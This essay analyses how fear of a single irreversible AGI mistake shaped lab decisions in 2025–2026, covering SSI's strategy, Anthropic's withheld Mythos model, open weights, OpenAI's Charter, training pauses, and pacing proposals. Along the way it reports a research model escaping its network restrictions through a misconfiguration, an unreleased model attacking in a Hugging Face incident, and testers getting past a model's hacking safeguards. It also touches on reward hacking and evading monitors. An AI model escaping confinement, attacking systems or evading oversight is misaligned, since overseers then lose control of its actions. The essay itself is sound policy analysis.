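Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Hetzner, 2024). The company describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one product, a safe superintelligence. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to insulate itself from short-term commercial pressure. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever's promise that the company would do nothing else until that first product was ready.

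The reasoning behind this plan is that the market endangers safety, because a company with customers has to keep up with its competitors' products instead of working until it is ready. This resembles Hassabis's hope for a secluded group of scientists. It also makes sense for somebody who once thought that AGI might emerge overnight, since the company would then learn little from years of selling weaker products. The drawback is that the first system the company released would also be the most powerful one ever built, and outsiders would have had no practice with anything like it from the same company.

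By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure of this plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether it was still a straight shot to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of the "rat race", but he thought superintelligence might take a long time, and he now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He thought most people, including most AI researchers, couldn't imagine systems much more powerful than those they used every day, and that reading an essay about such a system was no substitute for seeing it. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, and governments and the public would want to act.

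Patel had a different argument for gradual release. He said aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Patel and OpenAI value release largely because developers learn from it, whereas Sutskever was mostly thinking of what everyone else would learn. Sutskever's reason holds up better against the third premise. Even if engineers learn nothing from today's models that will work on a superintelligence, people who have seen a powerful AI may still demand rules for the next one.

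Sutskever also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He compared the first superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and could become a programmer or a doctor through trial and error. Learning on the job would make deployment less abrupt, but the system would gain many of its abilities after its makers had finished testing it. He thought several such AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time, so his plan didn't depend on a single winner.

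SSI has still released nothing. It was calling itself a straight-shot laboratory in July 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in the company and a supply of chips that would give it about ten times as much computing power. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that the company had raised $7 billion, that some investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, and that one investor expected a launch within days. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reported that the launch didn't happen and counted 28 months without a release.

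Sutskever has not sold a product, and his beliefs seem to explain this better than commercial motives do, because he could surely have sold something by now. But building superintelligence takes so much computing power that he needs investors, who eventually want a return, so avoiding customers has protected him from only some of the commercial pressure he wanted to escape.

### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's system card, a document describing the model and its tests, Mythos could find unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quotes a comparison in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred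 attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim was to give defenders a head start, and offers up to $100 million in free use. Zvi's *Claude Mythos* contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, which was a general precaution, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind and evidence that it was real.

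Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to withhold Mythos, and in the system card Anthropic judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. The decision to withhold the model therefore had little to do with a first critical try. It did depend on Anthropic's expectation that others would have similar abilities before long, including people who wouldn't use them safely. Anthropic expected to lose its lead, whereas someone who believed the first-mover premise might have tried to make it permanent. It used the time to have people repair software, much as Carlsmith suggests using a lead for safety work.

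Willison thought the caution was justified, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had independently noticed that AI-written reports of security flaws had gone from mostly worthless to often very good. The maintainers of the operating system OpenBSD had just fixed a 27-year-old flaw. OpenAI had no comparable outside evidence of danger when it held back GPT-2.

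The restriction lasted about two months.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | 150 more organisations in 15 countries (announced) |
| 9 June | The public, with extra safeguards |

Later in April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the model seemed only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI limited what most people could do with the model rather than who could use it. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a method that got past all of the model's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

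Anthropic then took a similar approach. Its public model, Claude Fable 5, was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company had quickly changed its view that no existing safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models widely once it had better safeguards, so it didn't break its word. But it had a strong commercial reason to decide that the safeguards were ready, because a rival was already selling a comparable model and Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models.

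OpenAI and Anthropic faced nearly the same risk in the same month and made different decisions. They seem to have disagreed mainly about how far to trust safeguards against hacking. Their views about AGI don't explain the difference well, since both companies try to learn from each model before building the next. The pressure to sell has also grown since Anthropic withheld its first Claude. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, shortly before going public.

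### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, because anyone with a copy can keep using the model. Zvi therefore thinks that developers can responsibly release closed models more aggressively than open ones. Users can also retrain an open model to obey requests it would have refused. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI recommended that anyone publishing the weights of a capable model first consider how a malicious person could modify it.

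The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce this danger by removing cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. In principle, leaving out dangerous knowledge should protect an open model better than training it to refuse, because a user who wants the knowledge has to put it back into the model.

But Anthropic's explanation of why Mythos is good at hacking suggests that this method has limits. A model that can understand and modify complex software can also find weaknesses in it, whether or not its training included examples of attacks. Moonshot probably could not have removed all of this skill without making its own model a worse programmer.

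Misuse prompted the removal and explains it without any belief about AGI. Moonshot also has commercial reasons to publish weights, since open models have won Chinese companies many users. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights on 4 November. During those days it could still have reacted to an unexpected problem, as OpenAI could between the stages of GPT-2's release.

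People who accept the one-chance argument can reasonably disagree about open weights. Those who mainly fear a permanent ruler have a reason to favour releasing them, because no company or government can cut others off from a model they have already downloaded. In 2023 OpenAI listed publishing models as one way to widen access, which it thought would help decentralise power. But a developer can't switch off the copies if a model turns out to be dangerous, so people who mainly fear a misaligned system have a reason to oppose release.

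Defenders benefit from the time open models take to catch up. After AI systems made new discoveries in cryptography, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that some such advances could be terrifying if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Anthropic's partners had Mythos for just under seven months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model matched the later Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index, though not necessarily at hacking. Seven months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but many organisations take longer to install the fixes.

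### Speeding up rivals or hiding power

A release can speed up rivals by showing them what is possible, attracting investment to the whole industry and giving them outputs to copy. Zvi adds that it can create a habit among companies of releasing models as soon as they are ready, which makes it harder for any one of them to wait. Anthropic evidently takes copying seriously, because Fable 5 also sends the weaker model requests that look like distillation attempts. That protects Anthropic's revenue as well as slowing the race.

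Secrecy is also dangerous, because a company can gain a great deal of power before anyone else notices. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it, and for fifteen weeks before the public got anything similar. Anthropic reported that its staff used the model heavily for coding, producing data and other work. Withholding it from the public therefore did little to slow Anthropic's own research and may have helped the company get further ahead. It also did not reduce the risk that a misaligned model might tamper with the company's systems or safety research from inside.

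Mythos also gave Anthropic working attacks on much of the world's software. Zvi remarks that the company could in theory have used them. Anthropic's researchers reported flaws to the software's maintainers, but a less scrupulous company or government might have kept them secret.

The argument that release speeds up rivals was probably strongest in 2022, when few people outside the laboratories knew what language models could do. By 2026 the leading companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, so one more launch was unlikely to change their plans much. The argument that unreleased models give companies hidden power has become stronger since 2022. AI does a growing share of AI research, so a company gains more from a model that only its own staff can use.

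Companies can avoid part of this dilemma by publishing information about a model without giving everyone access to it. Anthropic did this with Mythos, describing the model's abilities and failures at length and letting outside groups, including government organisations, test it. This let governments and software companies prepare without giving attackers a model to use or competitors outputs to copy. It seems the best approach companies have tried with a dangerous model, although news of a breakthrough may still make rivals hurry.

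Disclosure works only if the information arrives early and outsiders can check it. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to show the government their models before release, but Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and that its planned length had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Restricted access can also fail. In the month Anthropic announced Mythos, Transformer reported a leak involving the model and took this as a sign that the company's security wasn't good enough for such a dangerous model.

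Safe Superintelligence has not released a model or published a description of one. The chip supplier NVIDIA says it invested after getting "rare access" to the company's research. If that research succeeds, NVIDIA may know what the system can do long before the public does.

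## How the belief has shaped pauses, commitments and company control

A company that withholds a model from release can still use it to build the next one. If one bad system could end everyone's chances, withholding a model matters less than whether the company would stop building and whether its owners would let it stop while rivals carried on. OpenAI and Anthropic both made promises about this years before anyone could test them.

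### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

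OpenAI's promise responded to the premise that if one developer holds back, another will go ahead. OpenAI accepted this and tried to ensure that the leader wouldn't have to hurry because of OpenAI. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, removing a team usually lowers the risk, so the promise could help if rivals believed it.

However, OpenAI could easily avoid ever having to keep its promise to stop competing. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful and has good values. The rival must also be about to build AGI first, and when the lead changes every seven weeks or so, OpenAI can nearly always believe that it will win. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have enough influence, and a company that believes this won't readily conclude that it should drop out.

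OpenAI's commitment may be triggered soon. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest forecast could reasonably give Anthropic an even chance of building AGI within two years. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's promises to regulators, urged the company to confirm that it still stood by the commitment and to explain how it was preparing to carry it out.

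OpenAI had given some reason for doubt. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list that doesn't include the promise. Altman writes only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the omission and quoted a blog post in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

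In 2018 OpenAI was prepared to help a trustworthy developer win the race to AGI, but Altman now hopes that no single company will win. That may be what happens, given how close the leading companies are to each other. But if everyone is supposed to have the technology, no company has a reason to stop competing.

The Charter is still in force, but only weakly. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's for-profit company must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. The memorandum doesn't specify who would decide when OpenAI should step aside.

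### Who can tell OpenAI to stop

OpenAI also capped its shareholders' returns. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the cap was meant to keep the company from being tempted to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophic. A shareholder who has reached the cap gains nothing more if the company takes over the whole economy. The cap was a way of making the winner's prize smaller, which makes a pause easier to sustain in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

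OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. But Not For Private Gain points out in a comparison that the charitable mission now overrides profit only in decisions about safety and security.

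For those decisions, the memorandum requires directors to consider only the mission and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can order precautions, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance.

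It is less clear whether the committee could halt OpenAI in the middle of a race. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. All of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for a second independent director within a year, but OpenAI hadn't named one by September 2026. The nonprofit's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so a long halt could cost the nonprofit a great deal.

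The memorandum specifically mentions halting releases, but the model that did most of the attacking in the Hugging Face incident had never been released. The committee also has a broader right to approve safety and security decisions. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines this right, so outsiders can't tell whether the right covers a training run.

Even a fully independent committee might not stop development. The rules that make it independent are designed to keep greed out of the decision, but the one-chance argument gives unselfish people a reason to race too. Directors who care only about whether AGI benefits humanity could decide that stopping would let someone worse build it first, and that the mission therefore requires them to go faster.

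### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. According to Fortune's October report on Anthropic's filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Through a holding company, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce that vote. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

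The trust is meant to stop investors from putting profit ahead of Anthropic's purpose, and the founders' share keeps public shareholders from outvoting the founders. Together they should let Anthropic give up a lot of money for safety without shareholders blocking the decision. The trust could replace directors who refused to stop development, although the company can amend the trust's powers.

Neither arrangement restrains rivals. Trustees who expected OpenAI or a Chinese company to go ahead anyway would face the same choice as OpenAI's committee. The structure also does little to restrain the founders. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman objected to a plan that might have given Musk sole control of AGI because they were worried about this kind of power. Control by seven people is safer than control by one, but if Anthropic did win everything, very few people would have a say in what happened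 next.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

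This makes some sense for misuse, because withholding a hacking tool protects fewer people if criminals can already get a similar one elsewhere. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because each misaligned system is dangerous in its own right. If a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI adds another with an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 19%.

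In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, restraint lasts because each firm can respond to the other's moves. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards after a rival does, but doesn't commit it to raise them when a rival becomes more careful. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could gradually lead the rest to lower their safeguards.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. According to TIME, the company would still delay development if it believed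 both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

This change turns the fourth premise into company policy. The old promise mattered most when rivals were carrying on, which is the case Anthropic removed. The new condition is also easy to escape, because the industry's leader is often only slightly ahead. Still, a promise that a company would break under pressure can be worse than none, since governments might rely on it, and Anthropic at least withdrew its promise before a crisis.

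OpenAI's promise to stop further development when a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability has a different weakness because it appears only in the company's older framework. Not For Private Gain notes that in May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI can be penalized under California law for breaking this newer framework, which doesn't include the promise to stop.

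### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI soon had to use the older framework. On 7 August 2026, it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Eleven days later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at this level, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI said the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone.

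OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model in training used a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses to get past its network restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic has since announced its own delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted it.

| Company and date (2026) | Reason | What stopped | How long |
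|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Security of model weights and quality of alignment | Start of training for the next base model | At least six weeks |

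OpenAI restarted work in stages in August. It moved each kind of work to more isolated computers, starting with safety and alignment research, and ran smaller training runs to check the safeguards before the largest one. It also required closer monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

But OpenAI restarted the largest run before it had updated its framework to include the safeguards a model at the Critical level needs. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising its precautions at the moment it needed them. The September escape, which came 23 days after the restart, partly supported this complaint. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had cut many of its training systems' internet connections after July but kept some for measurements,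 logging and authentication. During the second pause, OpenAI's own AI agents searched for weaknesses and found them in almost every service that still had limited access. OpenAI then resumed training with no internet access.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. OpenAI remained among the leaders, and in early December Zvi described its GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman say the September pause had "a real competitive cost", but give no figure. The extra monitoring may cost more over a year than both pauses did, because it continues for as long as the models run.

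Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's October estimate that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic still took first place on Epoch AI's index when it released Fable 5 in June. Its staff had kept using Mythos while the company withheld it as a product, so Anthropic lost less than it would have by halting research.

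One company can therefore stop for a few weeks without dropping out of the race, but nobody has tried stopping for a year. The short pauses also left existing models in use and other research running, and both companies decided for themselves when they were ready to resume.

The August pause was also a small test of whether rivals would follow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had just argued, citing a 186-page risk report, that it didn't need a pause while its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was really stopping. Anthropic's decision fits the fourth premise but isn't strong evidence for it, because Anthropic said it had no need to stop rather than that it would lose too much by stopping.

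### The employees' letter

By then more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without stopping development. Willison notes that the signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever. Nearly half of those who had signed by the first day worked at Anthropic.

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that it asks for preparation to coordinate and doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the signers had the political climate in mind.

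The letter rests mainly on the fourth premise. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, it argues that no company or country can slow things down alone. This argument doesn't depend on anyone winning permanently. People who disagree about much else can support the letter because it keeps an option open. IFP, an American policy institute, answered with a report that explicitly recommends creating "option value" for cooperation by having the United States and China jointly draw up guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

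Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) may be wrong to call the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. If the labs are instead in a trust dilemma, like the states that Katzke and Futerman describe, reliable information about one another might be enough for them to slow down. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would also need penalties for cheating.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

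Amodei's two essays propose both. In June he wrote that policies meant to keep options open, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, weren't enough. His September essay puts information first, proposing that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for other companies, and Zvi reports that OpenAI has since agreed to at least some form of it.

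His second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though some of this would be legally difficult without government support. His third step is to seek agreement with China while keeping export controls.

Amodei also explains why he wants to slow down now, even though he thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn enough from today's models if they have time to study them, so he rejects the strong form of the premise that researchers can learn too little from early failures.

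In November Amodei proposed principles for a law, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day version, which exempts work on safety, security and alignment. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

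Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of takeoff to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but at the ratio Gould and Bostock found, even one year would require a wait of nearly six months for each AI model.

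The statistician Olle Häggström thinks the plan misjudges the danger altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He first pictured Amodei as proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but the 14-day wait made him revise this to 85 km/h. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models stand between today's AI and the dangerous kind. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days.

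The fog metaphor fits only if developers learn nothing as they proceed. Amodei thinks researchers learn more about what lies ahead by studying each model, and that proceeding slowly helps them do so. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the third premise, although they also disagree about whether stopping is possible.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of its delayed training run, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. The newsletter accepts that some date moved, because Anthropic's share prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month as a business risk, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. But Anthropic itself also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could check this if they can see what the model is working on and are free to report it.

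### Would China get there first?

Amodei is cautious about building AI, but he agrees with part of the argument for racing because he refuses to let authoritarian states build it first. He accepts the premise about first movers much more for countries than for companies. Anthropic takes the same position in its paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules that govern it. On this view, the United States can slow down only as much as its lead allows.

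ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that competition with China leaves the US more room to slow down than most people think. The article estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. It compares Chinese labs to cyclists riding in another rider's slipstream, who lose some of the benefit if the rider in front slows down.

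If American labs held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the best models might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more. But each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its computing power falls back less than one might expect.

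This weakens the fourth premise as an excuse for never slowing down alone, because it suggests that one country's restraint would also slow its main rival. The argument is weaker if the follower relies on spies, who could steal models that companies were holding back. The Chinese government also might not leave its labs' budgets unchanged once it had a chance to overtake. The article is about moderate slowdowns, and a halt of several years would give even a slow follower time to pass the leader.

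### A limit on how smart AI may become

On the day Amodei's second essay made the news, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit: an evolving cap on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also want many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

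They accept that a mistake could be permanent. They also accept the fourth premise, since they want shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. They resist the premise about a single winner, though their resistance is more a hope than a prediction. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every lab should be willing to say the same. This commitment doesn't specify what would trigger it, so nobody could tell when OpenAI had broken it, even though it sounds stronger than the Charter's promise.

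OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve problems.

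In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of a shared measure and gave the losses of Anthropic's own models. But he argued that loss misses too much of what makes a model capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores on the version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic uses.

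| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A cap on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. He would combine tests of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded auditors and a wait before internal use.

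In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If that held for the leading labs, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies would put more effort into everything the cap left out. But halving the speed would still slow progress more than the 60-day wait appears to.

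The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. OpenAI never proposed using perplexity by itself. It wants the first threshold to depend on monitoring because stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Kaplan agrees that they can. Both companies have also now published figures that help competitors judge their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms that can see each other's progress find it easier to stay slow, so publishing these figures may turn out to matter more than the choice of measure.

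### Governments and critics

President Trump has stated the premise about first movers as "Whoever wins AI wins," but his administration doesn't always act on it. In 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reports. A government that cared only about winning wouldn't have held back its own leading companies. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also advocated industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators, and the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline makes sense only if an accident in one country could harm the other, whichever country is ahead.

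Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competition. Some of the plan could have that effect, since a rich company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new one. The waiting period would do the opposite, because it would slow whoever was ahead the most and give followers time to catch up. Even if the accusation is correct, the four premises could still be true, because a company can profit from a rule that is needed anyway.

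An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation. The essay suggests that influential people in China accept the premise about irreversible loss of control, a point American officials often leave out when they cite China as the reason to hurry. But the essay doesn't bind the government, and neither statement offered to slow down. If both sides fear losing control irreversibly, they are closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma.

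The harshest criticism of Anthropic came on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite its February decision to drop the unilateral pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers who share Anthropic's fears to people who want AI to advance faster. Although they can't all accept the same premises, they could agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings.

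Amodei's defence is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies soon take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead also encourages everyone else to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully. The second concession makes it harder to argue that Anthropic has to be first.
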